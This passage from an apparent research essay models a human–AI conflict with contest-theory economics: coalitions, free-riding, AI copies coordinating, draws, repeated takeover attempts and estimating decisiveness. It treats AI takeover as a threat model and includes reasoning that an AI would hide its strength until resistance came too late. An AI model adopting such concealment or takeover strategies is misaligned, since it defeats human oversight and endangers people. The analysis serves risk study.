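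In the ratio form, the odds of winning each battle are the effective ratio raised to the power m, so the odds of winning a war that requires a lead of L battles are the same ratio raised to the power mL. With m = 0.5 and θ = 10, an AI with equal resources wins 76% of single battles but 99% of wars that require a lead of four.

The odds would change during the war if one side used up its resources faster than the other. Klumpp (2021), in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, shows that this need not happen when each side has a fixed budget with no other use. In equilibrium, both sides spend the same percentage of their remaining budgets in any given battle, so the ratio of their budgets stays the same. That percentage rises when the side with the smaller budget is close to winning. Klumpp verified this equilibrium only for m up to 0.5.

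When effort instead reduces a side's payoff, early results can affect later ones. Klumpp describes earlier research on contests in which the first side to win a set number of battles takes the prize. A side that falls behind has less reason to put effort into catching up, so the leader can more easily extend its lead. Because of this momentum, luck in the first few battles has a lasting effect. An AI that won the opening battles by surprise could therefore benefit more than a model with constant odds implies.

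*Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner 2012) models a war as a tug-of-war between two nations that send a new fighter to each battle. Each fighter's effort is multiplied by his nation's fighting ability, and the fighter with the larger product always wins. Each fighter knows how much he values victory, but his opponent doesn't. This uncertainty makes the results unpredictable even though the battles themselves involve no luck, and the equilibrium chances of winning follow a version of the ratio form.

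In Häfner's model, the materially weaker nation fights more aggressively, and fighting is fiercest when the stronger nation is on the edge of defeat. Wars between very unequal nations are also shorter, as they are in the constant-odds model. In that model, equal sides fight 100 battles on average before one leads by ten, but if one side has odds of 10 to 1 in each battle, the average is only about 12. People fighting a much stronger AI would therefore have little time to learn from their defeats.

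### How the balance changes with scale

Political scientists often express the relative ease of attack and defence as a single number. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a similar definition by Sean Lynn-Jones doesn't fix the level of defence, so it implicitly assumes that the balance is the same at every level. If the balance is a constant 3 to 1, an attacker who spends $3 million can just overcome a defender who spends $1 million, and an attacker who spends $6 million can just overcome a defender who spends $2 million. The ratio form assumes the same scale invariance.

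Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption and ask what happens when both sides invest more. They use contest success functions that give the attacker's expected degree of success rather than its chance of victory.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose and spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few. Each point has room for a limited number of troops, and the attacker needs a local advantage to break through. In one version, the front has ten points, each with room for one unit of force per side, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through there.

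A second model concerns software vulnerabilities. Both sides search for them at random, and the attacker can exploit only those that the defender hasn't found. The table gives results for the invasion and for a system with ten vulnerabilities, where a unit of effort finds one on average.

| Units committed by each side | Force that breaks through | Vulnerabilities only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
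| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides increase their investment equally, the attacker's success rises at first and then falls to zero. Low investment leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit, but with enough investment the defender covers everything.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings of 1944 to illustrate the invasion model. The Allies' disinformation forced the German army to spread out over many plausible landing sites, so the Allies had superior forces at the beaches they chose. If both sides' armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended each site more easily.

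Saturation of this kind would also limit what intelligence can achieve. Suppose a system has ten vulnerabilities, and an AI searches for them with ten times the defenders' effective effort. By the time the defenders have found one, the AI has found all ten and can exploit the other nine. That number falls to five when the defenders have found five, and to zero when they have found them all. Being more capable would not help the AI in any of these cases, because it has already found every vulnerability.

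This reassuring result depends on a fixed number of vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that better search tools would decisively favour defenders only if the tools could find the great majority of flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. Until then, more effort by both sides could help the attacker. They also show that the defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws, because more of the flaws the attacker finds are then ones the defender has already found. Automated tools may well lead both sides to the same flaws.

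Missile defence is probably an exception to the pattern. If each interceptor destroys its target 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through when ten missiles face ten interceptors, and ten get through when 100 face 100. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at every scale, unless the defender can build something like a wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because interceptors would get in each other's way. They think saturation is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover in a fixed area and attack several targets in turn, but they consider it far from certain.

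For saturation to protect people, a fully defended target must be practically impossible to take. This never happens under the ratio form, because an attacker who commits any resources has some chance of success. When people have to hold every target, even tiny chances add up. With 1,000 independent targets and a 0.1% chance of success at each, an AI would have a 63% chance of taking at least one.

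## Coalitions of weaker players against one strong player

A conflict between people and an AI would involve many people, who might act together or separately. Consider an AI with a strength of 100 facing 200 people with a strength of 1 each, where strength means input multiplied by effectiveness. The people are twice as strong as the AI in total, but whether they are the favourites depends on how they organise and on the decisiveness parameter m.

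### Pooling against separate entry

If people pool their strength, the contest has two sides. If they compete separately, it has 201 contestants. Jia and colleagues note that formulas of this kind extend naturally to many contestants. In the ratio form, each contestant's chance is still its share of the total score, where a score is strength raised to the power m. The AI's chance is therefore

100^m / (100^m + 200^m) against a pool, and

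100^m / (100^m + 200) against separate people.

At m = 1, both formulas give the AI a 100/300, or 33%, chance of winning. At m = 2, the AI's score is 10,000 and the pool's is 40,000, so the AI wins 20% of the time. At the same m, 200 separate people have scores that add up to 200, and the AI wins 98% of the time.

Pooling multiplies people's odds by 200^(m − 1), which is 1 at m = 1, 14 at m = 1.5 and 200 at m = 2. Once m exceeds about 1.15, the AI is favoured against separate people but not against the pool. The table shows the AI's chance of winning when people form several equal groups that compete with one another as well as with the AI.

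| Number of groups | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 26% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 18% | 33% | 71% | 93% |
| 200 | 5% | 33% | 98% | 99.98% |

At m = 2, a group of 200 people would do better together than separately, even if poor coordination wasted 90% of their strength. At m = 0.5, they would do better apart, because luck matters so much that 200 independent entries give them a better chance of winning than one strong entry.

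The formula for separate entry assumes that everyone competes at once. If people instead challenged the AI one at a time, and the challenges were independent and didn't weaken it, the AI would survive all 200 challenges 98% of the time at m = 2 but only 14% of the time at m = 1. In both versions, if the AI loses, a single person wins and might not share the winnings with the others.

The difference form works poorly for contests with many weak entrants. With k = 0.04, the AI's score is about 55, while a person who contributes nothing still has a score of 1, so 200 such people would have a combined 79% chance of beating the AI.

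### How a group's input adds up

A coalition's strength does not have to equal the sum of its members' efforts. According to Jia and colleagues, Johannes Münster extended Skaperdas's axioms to groups in 2009. In his version, each group has a single score that depends on all its members' inputs, and further assumptions determine how those inputs combine. For example, if moving a unit of effort from one member to another never changes the group's chances of winning, only the sum of their efforts can matter.

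*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) describes three common rules for calculating a group's input, which may be the sum of its members' inputs, the largest of them or the smallest. If three allies contribute 1, 5 and 10 units, the group's input is 16 under the first rule, 10 under the second and 1 under the third.

Money for a shared defence fund adds up. A search for a flaw in an AI's software is closer to the best-member rule, because one good discovery may be enough. Containing a dangerous system could follow the weakest-member rule if the system can escape from the most careless laboratory. Under that rule, a new ally can never increase the group's input and may reduce it. The 200 people in the example have twice the AI's strength only if their efforts add up. Under the best-member or weakest-member rule, their group input would be 1, and the AI would win 99% of the time at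 m = 1.

### Free-riding

Even where efforts add up, each member decides how much to contribute, and a member who contributes nothing still benefits if the group wins. In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson suggested that this problem could make large groups less effective than small ones, an idea now known as the group size paradox.

Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, analysed groups of different sizes competing for a prize that every member of the winning group enjoys in full. Survival would be such a prize. If m is 1 and each unit of effort costs 1, the group's total effort in equilibrium follows the same formula as a single player's:

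X = V · p(1 − p),

where V is one member's stake and p is the group's chance of winning. The number of members doesn't appear in the formula. A larger group produces the same total, and one person could provide all of it while the rest did nothing.

A coalition can be much less likely to win when its members decide separately how much to contribute. Suppose an AI is ten times as effective as people (θ = 10) and has a stake of 100, and each of 200 people also has a stake of 100. If each person decides separately, they contribute 8.3 units in total and the AI wins 91% of the time, the same as it would against one person. If they acted as a single player that counted the benefit to everyone, their stake would be 20,000. They would then contribute 907 units, or about 4.5 each, and the AI would win 5% of the time.

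A group's size neither helps nor hurts it in this model. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* summarises research on prizes that members don't have to divide as showing that the larger group is at least as likely to win as the smaller one. The larger group does worse if its members have to divide the prize, because each member's stake shrinks as membership grows. If the 200 people were fighting for a prize of 100 that they would split equally, each would have a stake of 0.5 and the odds would be 2,000 to 1 in the AI's favour.

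These results depend on every unit of effort being equally burdensome. For most people, the sixtieth hour of work in a week is much harder than the first. Esteban and Ray (2001) find in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* that when the burden rises at least as steeply as the square of effort, larger groups are more effective even if their members have to divide the whole prize. When it rises less steeply, larger groups still have the advantage if enough of the prize benefits every member at once.

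With quadratic costs, a larger group can produce the same total effort at a lower cost to each member. At a given chance of winning, four times as many members produce twice the total effort if each member enjoys the whole prize. If they have to divide the whole prize among themselves, their smaller shares exactly cancel this gain. Rising marginal costs may therefore favour a large human coalition over an AI that acts as one player, unless the AI can buy more computing power at a constant price.

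Groups can also punish members who don't contribute. Hwang examines a proposal from evolutionary biology that weapons which kill at a distance let large groups punish cheats with little risk to each punisher. Under Lanchester's square law, ten punishers who attack one cheat from a distance lose only 0.05 fighters, a risk of 0.5% each. With 100 punishers and ten cheats, the risk is still 0.5% if the cheats fight side by side, but falls to 0.05% if they fight one at a time. Hwang finds that larger groups have an advantage if the cheats are even slightly worse than the punishers at acting together.

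### Fighting over the spoils

Allies who win may then fight each other over the prize. If they expect this, they have less reason to contribute to the victory. In theory, this can make an alliance unattractive, yet alliances are common. Kai Konrad and other economists call this the alliance puzzle.

An example with three equally strong contestants shows how serious the problem can be. The prize is worth 100, m is 1 and each unit of effort costs 1. If all three compete separately, each has an expected payoff of 11.1. The next table shows what happens if two of them ally against the third.

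| What the allies expect after winning | Alliance's chance of winning | Each ally's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A second contest between them for the whole prize | 20% | 3.0 |
| An equal split | 33% | 11.1 |
| Both enjoy the whole prize | 50% | 37.5 |

In a second contest between the allies, each would put in 25 units of effort for an even chance of winning 100, so reaching that contest is worth only 25 to each of them. The outsider stands to win the full 100, so it fights much harder. Even a guaranteed equal split would leave the allies only as well off as if each had fought alone.

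In a conflict with an AI, survival would be like the bottom row, since one country's survival doesn't use up another's. Control over the technology afterwards might be closer to the top row. A coalition that has agreed in advance on who will control any captured AI systems would have more reason to fight for the joint victory.

Infighting also depends on how decisive the outside conflict is. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2004) models players who divide their resources between production, fighting inside their group and fighting other groups. It finds a "group cohesion effect", in which players devote less to fighting their own allies when the contest between groups becomes more decisive. A high m would therefore increase both people's need for unity and their incentive to maintain it.

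Being the strongest player can be a disadvantage when others choose their alliances. Hwang models coalitions among social classes and finds that, as economic conflict escalates, the other classes may exclude a politically superior class, which can leave it worse off. An AI that people recognised as the strongest player might provoke a similar coalition, so it would have a reason to hide its strength until a coalition would form too late to stop it.

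### What groups do in experiments

Sheremeta's survey finds that subjects in almost all experiments on group contests contribute more than these models predict in equilibrium. In experiments by Abbink and colleagues and by Ahn and colleagues, two groups of four competed in a lottery, and contributions reached five times the predicted level, with very little free-riding.

A 1993 field experiment by Erev and colleagues also supports this. They paid people to pick oranges in groups. Output was 35% higher when the more productive group won a bonus, and it tended to rise over time, whereas it tended to fall when people were paid for their own oranges or shared their group's earnings equally.

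The group size paradox also fails in the laboratory. Kugler and colleagues had groups of three compete against groups of five for a prize of 150. With an equal split, the theory predicted contributions of 7.8 units from each member of the smaller group and 2.8 from each member of the larger one. That adds up to 23.4 units against 14, so the smaller group should have won more often, but the larger group was more likely to win. Sheremeta reports the same pattern in every experiment on group size in his survey, including those with one person against four.

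How a group combines its members' inputs affects who contributes. When only the weakest member's input counted, free-riding almost disappeared. When only the best member's input counted, members who valued the prize most contributed most of the effort. Communication, leadership and the power to punish free-riders all increased cooperation, but they often made both groups spend more on fighting each other. Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2018) found higher effort in contests involving groups of mixed ability than in contests between uniform groups, contrary to several theoretical predictions.

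In the experiment closest to a conflict with an AI, Deck and colleagues let defenders form an alliance against an attacker. The attacker saw whether they had allied and how much they had spent on defence before deciding what to do. In theory, an alliance should have increased the defenders' payoffs but also made a successful attack more likely. In the experiment, payoffs did rise, but successful attacks became less likely.

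This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and cooperation among four people who can see the benefits may not extend to billions. In the earlier example with 200 people, contributing five times the equilibrium amount would reduce the AI's chance of winning from 91% to 67% if it didn't respond, while full unity would reduce it to 5%. Extra contributions of the kind seen in laboratories would therefore close only part of the gap.

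### Divided movements

Park and Tegmark model a struggle between a movement to restrict AI and one to replace workers with it, and they also let each side be divided. The movement to restrict AI faces a coalition of companies and their supporters, rather than an AI acting for itself.

The restricting movement has h parts and the replacement movement has a parts. (Park and Tegmark use m and n for these numbers, but m already means decisiveness here.) If the replacement movement has s times the total strength of its rival and each movement divides its strength equally, the restricting movement's odds in a battle between two parts are

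(a / (s · h))^(1/R).

R is the randomness parameter, equal to 1/m, so strength counts for more when R is small.

The battles form a tug-of-war. The restricting movement wins the whole conflict once it is a battles ahead and loses once it is h battles behind. If r is the replacement movement's odds in one battle, the restricting movement's overall chance is

(1 − r^h) / (1 − r^(h + a)),

or h/(h + a) when r is exactly 1. Division therefore has two opposing effects. It makes each part weaker, but it also lets the movement lose more battles before it is beaten. The table gives the restricting movement's chance when its opponents have ten parts and R is 1.

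| Parts in the restricting movement | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 39% |
| 4 | 97% | 62% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

A little division helps a movement whose opponents are as strong as it is, but severely hurts its chances against much stronger ones. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever s is large enough, and that the movement's chance of winning falls towards zero as it splits into more parts.

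How much unity helps depends on R. At s = 4, splitting from one part into four reduces the movement's chance of winning from 84% to less than 0.01% when R is 0.5, but only from 37% to 6% when R is 2. If every battle were a coin flip, the movement with more parts would be the favourite. This is hard to believe, because a movement could then improve its chances by dividing in name only. The warning about division is more convincing when strength decides most battles.

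Park and Tegmark also ask why people who would gain from uniting might not do so. Each member has to give something up now for a better chance of benefits later, and any member can veto the merger. With s = 4, going from two parts to one raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, so a member benefits from merging only if victory is worth at least 4.7 times what they give up. Members may refuse if they care little about the future, underestimate the harm they face, or think the opponent is either too strong to beat or too weak to worry about.

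Park and Tegmark cite historical cases as what they call preliminary corroboration. In Napoleon's first Italian campaign, for example, 38,000 French troops defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by separating the two armies and beating each in turn. Such cases show that a coalition can lose because it is divided. But since the divided side lost in every case cited, they can't be used to estimate how often divided coalitions win, or the right value of R.

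### Many copies of an AI

An AI might also be a coalition, because its developers or the AI itself could run many copies. If its strength of 100 comes from 100 copies of strength 1 each, the copies face the same choice between pooling and competing separately. At m = 2, the AI side's chances against the 200 people are as follows.

| | People pool | People compete separately |
|---|---|---|
| Copies pool | 20% | 98% |
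| Copies compete separately | 0.2% | 33% |

The better-coordinated side has a large advantage, and copies may find coordination easier than people do. If they all want the same outcome, each one values the whole benefit of victory and has no reason to free-ride or fight over the spoils. They might also predict each other's decisions without communicating. In Park and Tegmark's model, a united restricting movement has a 60% chance against opponents who have four times its strength but are split into ten parts, and only a 20% chance if those opponents are united as well.

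Copies of the same software may still have different goals. Copies with different instructions could work against each other, and if each copy wanted resources for itself, they would have the same problems as human allies. People could then try to divide them, for example by offering some copies a better deal than they would get from a joint victory.

Copies may also fail together. At m = 2, a thousand copies pooling their strength beat the same 200 people pooling theirs 96% of the time. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of breaking down, about 900 remain and the AI side still wins 95% of the time. If a single flaw has a 10% chance of disabling every copy at once, the AI side wins only 87% of the time, and adding more copies could not raise its chance above 90%. An AI could reduce this risk by making its copies different from one another, but they might then find it harder to coordinate.

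## Draws and stalemates

The formulas so far always produce a winner, but a real conflict can end with neither side able to defeat the other. The simplest way to allow for this is to add a constant, s, to the denominator of the ratio form. If A is the AI's strength and H is people's strength, the chances are

AI victory: A^m / (A^m + H^m + s)

human victory: H^m / (A^m + H^m + s)

draw: s / (A^m + H^m + s).

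Franke and Metzger (2023), in *Repeated Contests with Draws*, suggest thinking of a draw as a win for a hypothetical third contestant whose effort never changes. This contestant's strength is s when m is 1, as it is in the examples below unless stated otherwise.

If the AI has a strength of 100, people have a strength of 1, and s is 50, the AI wins 66% of the time, 33% of conflicts end in a draw, and people win less than 1% of the time. An overwhelming advantage can therefore make defeat very unlikely without making victory nearly certain. With s at 50, the AI needs a strength of only 49 to reduce its chance of defeat to 1%, but 5,049 to raise its chance of victory to 99%. If draws were impossible, a strength of 99 would do both.

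Blavatskyy derived this kind of formula from axioms in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (2010). In Yu's restatement, one axiom is a weaker version of scale invariance, under which doubling every input leaves the contestants' relative chances of winning unchanged but may change the chance of a draw. Under another, a side's chance of winning, given that none of its rivals wins, depends only on its own input. In the example, the AI therefore wins two thirds of the conflicts that people don't win, however strong people are. This is questionable, because strong resistance that falls short of victory seems more likely to produce a stalemate than weak resistance does.

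The axiom is more plausible in a race against time. Jia and colleagues cite Glenn Loury's 1979 model of patent races as a natural application of the formula. Suppose an AI would take one year on average to complete a plan for taking control, and people would take 100 years on average to disable it. Suppose also that events that end the conflict undecided, such as the AI losing its power supply, happen once every two years on average. If all three arrive at random, the AI again has a 66% chance of winning, people have less than a 1% chance, and the chance of a draw is 33%.

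### Draws between close rivals

Jia (2012), in *Contests with the Probability of a Draw*, derives draws from the sides' performances. Each side's performance depends on its input and luck, as in his derivation of the ratio form, but a side now wins only if it outperforms its rival by more than a threshold. If the better performance has to be more than g times the other, the AI's chance of victory is

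A^m / (A^m + g^m · H^m),

and people's chance is the same expression with A and H swapped. The remainder is the chance of a draw. If the threshold is a difference between performances instead of a ratio, Jia's model leads to the formula with the constant s.

In *Contests with draws*, Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019) start from an ordinary contest, which always has a winner, and transform its probabilities. A side with chance q of winning the ordinary contest has chance Γ(q) of winning when draws are possible, where Γ rises from 0 to 1 and gets steeper as q increases. The two sides' chances of winning therefore add up to less than 1, and the remainder, which is the chance of a draw, is largest when the sides are equal.

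Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's main example is a promotion that a candidate gets only by beating a rival at two tasks. If the candidate's chance of winning each task is q, and the tasks are independent, the chance of promotion is q². A draw occurs when each candidate wins one task. With t tasks the chance of promotion is q^t, and the formula also works when t is not a whole number. In another interpretation, the sides compete for a scarce resource, such as possession of the ball in soccer or territory in war, and a side's chance of victory rises more than proportionally with its share.

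The table compares the chance of a draw in the three versions, each calibrated so that two sides of strength 10 draw half the time.

| AI's strength | People's strength | Constant (s = 20) | Threshold (g = 3) | Two tasks (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 17% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 15% | 20% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

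Draws become rare in every version when only the AI grows stronger. When both sides grow equally, draws become rarer only in the version with the constant. When people grow stronger but stay behind the AI, draws become slightly rarer in that version and much more common in the other two. People who would be satisfied with a draw therefore have more to gain from catching up if draws depend on how close the sides are.

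Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak mention an objection to the constant from research on sport: teams should draw more often when they have invested similar amounts in talent, not when their total investment is small. They also cite an analysis of soccer matches by Yıldızparlak in which their own formula and Jia's ratio threshold both fitted better than the constant. Estimates of t for the leading European leagues were close to 1.44, which implies that evenly matched teams draw about 26% of the time. These results show that the constant isn't a safe default, although soccer is a poor guide to how often wars end in stalemate.

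The versions also give the weaker side, here people, different chances of outright victory. With strengths of 1,000 and 10, people win 1 time in 103 with the constant, 1 in 301 with the threshold and 1 in 10,201 with two tasks. Because a side must win both tasks, its odds of victory against defeat are the square of its odds on a single task. A researcher who discarded the draws would therefore estimate an m twice the m for each task.

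An AI might have to prevail at many tasks to take control, such as securing energy, chips and communications. With ten independent tasks and a tenfold advantage in strength at each, it would win 39% of the time and almost all other conflicts would be draws. With a hundredfold advantage it would win 91% of the time. The formula treats both sides alike, however, so people would also have to prevail at all ten tasks to win. If cutting off the AI's electricity were enough to defeat it, many of the conflicts the formula counts as draws would be human victories.

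### Who benefits from a draw

Goel and Goyal (2023) point out in *Optimal tie-breaking rules* that a boxing champion usually keeps the title if a championship fight is drawn. People would be in the champion's position if a stalemate left them in control of governments, factories and data centres. In the example with strengths of 100 and 1 and an s of 50, they would then stay in control 34% of the time. If a stalemate instead left the AI holding what it had already seized, and this was enough for it to govern, people would stay in control only 0.7% of the time with the same strengths.

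Counting every draw as a human success reproduces some of the defence advantages discussed earlier. Yu's proof implies that a contest with headstarts is equivalent to one with a constant s in which a lottery settles the draws and each side's chance of winning a draw is proportional to its headstart. Awarding all the draws to people is therefore the same as giving them a headstart of s, an advantage that fades as inputs grow. With Jia's ratio threshold, it is the same as giving them a defence multiplier of g, an advantage that persists as inputs grow.

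Both sides might also value a draw somewhere between victory and defeat. Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson (2016), in *All-Pay Auctions with Ties*, describe political gridlock as a partial victory for a party that has lost ground. A stalemate could be bad for everyone, for example if the two sides had destroyed most of what they were fighting over. So the values the two sides place on a draw don't have to add up to the value of a victory.

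### How draws affect effort

Goel and Goyal study contests in which a rule decides who gets the prize after a draw. They find that both sides make less effort the more likely the rule is to favour the stronger side, at least where the chance of a draw is highest between equals. If the sides are equal, the rule generally does not affect their effort.

The formula for Jia's version also applies to an AI that is stronger because it is more effective. In the table, θ is 10, m is 1, g is 3, and each side has a stake of 100.

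| Result of a draw | Input of each side | AI's final chance |
|---|---|---|
| Draws impossible | 8.3 | 90.9% |
| AI gets the prize | 3.1 | 96.8% |
| Coin flip | 10.4 | 86.8% |
| People get the prize | 17.8 | 76.9% |

If a draw leaves people in control, the AI has to win clearly, which makes the contest more even and gives both sides more reason to fight. People's expected payoff rises from 0.8 without draws to 5.3 with them, even though people commit more than twice as much. So the discouragement effect is weaker when people only have to avoid losing.

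Draws in which nobody gets the prize can also change how much effort each side makes. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak find that two equal sides with stakes of 100 each commit 25 units in an ordinary lottery, 26.5 when t is 1.44, and 25 again when t is 2. Effort can rise because a side now gains from beating its rival conclusively. With three tasks, each side would commit only about 19 units, and this is an equilibrium only if a draw is worth more than about 8. If a draw were worthless, a 12.5% chance of winning 100 would be worth less than the units committed, and each side would do better to commit nothing. In the version with the constant, however, the possibility of a worthless draw reduces the effort of equal sides.

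In Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's model, making a draw more attractive does not otherwise change the efforts of equal sides. A draw is most likely when the sides are equal, and a slight change in effort from that point barely affects its chance. But if one side lacks the resources to match the other, the stronger side responds to a more attractive draw by reducing its effort, which makes a draw more likely. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak suggest that this may explain why soccer leagues seeking more competitive matches raised the reward for a win from two points to three and kept a draw at one. The same effect would be welcome for people with fewer resources than an AI, because a settlement that the AI found tolerable could lead it to attack less forcefully.

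The possibility of a draw can prevent fighting altogether. In the model by Gelder and colleagues, luck plays no part, and a side wins only if its input exceeds its rival's by more than a fixed margin. Suppose victory is worth 100 units of input to each side and a draw is worth 60. If the margin is at least 40 units, a side would have to commit more than 40 units to win, but victory is worth only 40 more than a draw, so neither side commits anything.

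This peace breaks down much more easily if one side is far more effective. An AI with θ = 10 could create a lead of 40 human units with just over 4 of its own units, so the margin would have to be at least 400 to deter it. With smaller margins, the sides usually choose their inputs at random, sometimes trying to win and sometimes only to draw. Jia finds that some contests with draws have more than one equilibrium. In those contests, the stakes and capabilities alone don't determine how hard each side fights.

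### Trying again after a draw

A draw is worth much less to people if the AI can try again at little cost. Suppose that in each round the AI has a 5% chance of victory, a 1% chance of defeat and a 94% chance of a draw, after which it tries again. Its chance of eventual victory is

0.05 + 0.94 × 0.05 + 0.94² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.94) = 83%.

The AI is five times as likely to win a round as to lose it. Because draws are replayed, its odds of winning the whole conflict are also five to one.

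| Rounds | AI has won | People have won | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 7.7% | 53.9% |
| 50 | 79.6% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

The conflict lasts about 17 rounds on average. If each attempt took the AI a year to prepare, people would have more than a decade on average to improve their defences. If each took an hour, the delay would barely help them.

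Franke and Metzger show that when draws are replayed in the version with the constant, and each side keeps its own input the same in every round, the contest as a whole is equivalent to an ordinary lottery without draws. With strengths of 100 and 1, the AI eventually wins 99% of the time whether s is 50 or 5,000, though the average contest lengthens from 1.5 rounds to about 50.

In the other versions, replaying draws gives the stronger side a better chance than an ordinary lottery. An AI with a tenfold advantage wins 90.9% of ordinary lotteries. If every draw is replayed, it eventually wins 96% of the time with a threshold of g = 3, and 99% of the time with two tasks.

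Franke and Metzger find that replays also lead contestants to commit more in total than in an ordinary lottery when they choose their inputs afresh in each round. For example, suppose two equal sides have stakes of 100, s is 50 and the number of rounds is unlimited. Each side commits 12.5 units per round and the contest lasts three rounds on average, so each commits 37.5 units on average, compared with 25 in a single lottery without draws.

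The results differ if both sides must commit their inputs for all future rounds at the start. If there is no last round, their planned inputs shrink towards zero and draws become more and more likely. Franke and Metzger show that the contest may then never produce a winner. So a stalemate can last because both sides have planned to wind down the fighting.

The 83% figure assumes that the chances stay the same in every round, but people may learn from each attempt. If they halved the AI's chance of victory after every draw and their own chance also halved, the AI would eventually win only about 10% of the time and 88% of conflicts would never be decided. If the chances per round stayed the same but each draw had a 10% chance of exposing the AI and letting people shut it down, the AI would eventually win 32% of the time. If the AI learned faster than people did, its chances could instead improve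 with every attempt.

Whether an AI would keep trying also depends on how much it values the stalemate. With a 5% chance of victory and a 1% chance of losing everything, an attempt is worthwhile only if the stalemate is worth less to the AI than five sixths of a victory, even if the attempt uses no resources. If people could make the stalemate worth more than that to the AI, the AI would do better not to try.

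## What wars, sports and simulated battles show about decisiveness

In the ratio form, a side's log-odds of winning equal m times the logarithm of the input ratio, so plotting the first against the second gives a straight line with slope m. Suppose armies win 62% of their battles when they outnumber the enemy two to one and 72.5% when they outnumber it four to one. The log-odds then rise from 0.49 to 0.97 as the logarithm of the ratio rises from 0.69 to 1.39, so m is about 0.7.

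Each real battle has its own ratio and happens only once, so researchers estimate m with logistic regression, which finds the value that makes the recorded victories and defeats most probable. The regression can also include a constant for a side's log-odds at equal inputs. In the ratio form, this constant is m times the logarithm of θ, so an error in m causes an error in θ. If a side wins 75% of its battles against equal numbers, its θ is 4.8 when m is 0.7 but 1.7 when m is 2.

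Equally effective sides with equal inputs each win half the time whatever m is, and a side with an enormous advantage almost always wins, so neither kind of contest tells us much about m. Contests are most informative when the favourite wins about eleven times in twelve. At an m of 0.7, that takes an advantage of about 31 to 1, which very few armies have had in a recorded battle.

### Conditions and hazards

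The regression breaks down if the stronger side always wins, because a higher m then always fits better and the estimate grows without limit. A similar problem arises when researchers estimate each contestant's strength from results. Jia and colleagues therefore require data to meet the Ford condition, which holds if, however we divide the contestants into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. An AI that won all 100 of its contests against people would violate this condition. Its record would fit odds of 100 to 1 or a billion to 1, and we could conclude only that its chance of winning each contest was probably above 97%.

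Jia and colleagues also adopt standards that the economist Uwe Sunde proposed for a study of professional tennis. He preferred contests between two individuals, because a team's performance also depends on how well its members cooperate and whether some leave the work to others. The contestants should know the prize and each other's characteristics, and they shouldn't hold back for the sake of later contests. Tennis comes fairly close to meeting these standards, but wars meet almost none of them.

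Effort is seldom observable, so researchers substitute something they can count. Studies of war have used troop numbers, and one study of civil wars used casualties. Casualties are a particularly awkward substitute because they depend on how the fighting went as well as on each side's effort.

Inputs can also respond to events during a contest. Jia and Skaperdas note that an army may commit less once victory is secure, or give up when it has no hope of winning. If the losing army stops sending reinforcements, the final totals make the winner look stronger than it was at the start, and the estimate of m comes out too high. If the winning army relaxes, the estimate comes out too low. Jia and Skaperdas expect the problem to be smaller in large battles, which both sides usually enter intending to win.

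Economists sometimes get around such feedback with an instrumental variable, something that changes a side's input but affects the result in no other way. Research on civil conflict has used rainfall. This could work for battles if a drought months earlier had shrunk an army, but not if rain on the day turned the battlefield to mud.

Even with good data, the common formulas can be very hard to tell apart. In 1965, two psychologists compared normal and logistic noise on three data sets and found that normal noise gave considerably better predictions. A year later, another psychologist found that logistic noise did better on all six of his data sets. A study of the 1986 baseball season found almost no difference.

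### Basketball and a virtual world

Jia tried to remove feedback from data on National Basketball Association games. Teams may ease off after securing first place in their division or losing any chance of reaching the playoffs, so he dropped games played after 31 March. He also dropped every game in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches rest their best players once a game is decided.

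Dropping these games could make basketball look less decisive than it is. Better teams build most of the big leads, so the rule removes many of the favourites' wins and few of their defeats.

Jia compared the formulas using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another, averaged over the parameter values considered plausible beforehand. On a common scale, a factor above 10 is strong evidence and above 100 is decisive. Jia and Skaperdas report that the version with normal noise did best, ahead of both the ratio form and the logistic difference form.

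Normally distributed noise suits basketball because the score is the sum of many separate attempts. But professional teams are fairly close in ability, so the data contain little direct evidence about very large gaps, where the choice of noise distribution matters most.

Virtual worlds offer far more data than sport or war. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, worked with a game developer to collect data on 19,229 battles from January 2011. An earlier version of the project, *Comparing Contest Success Functions* (Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri, 2016), identifies the game as *EVE Online*, in which thousands of players share one world. The game's records show what each side committed, which removes much of the measurement problem.

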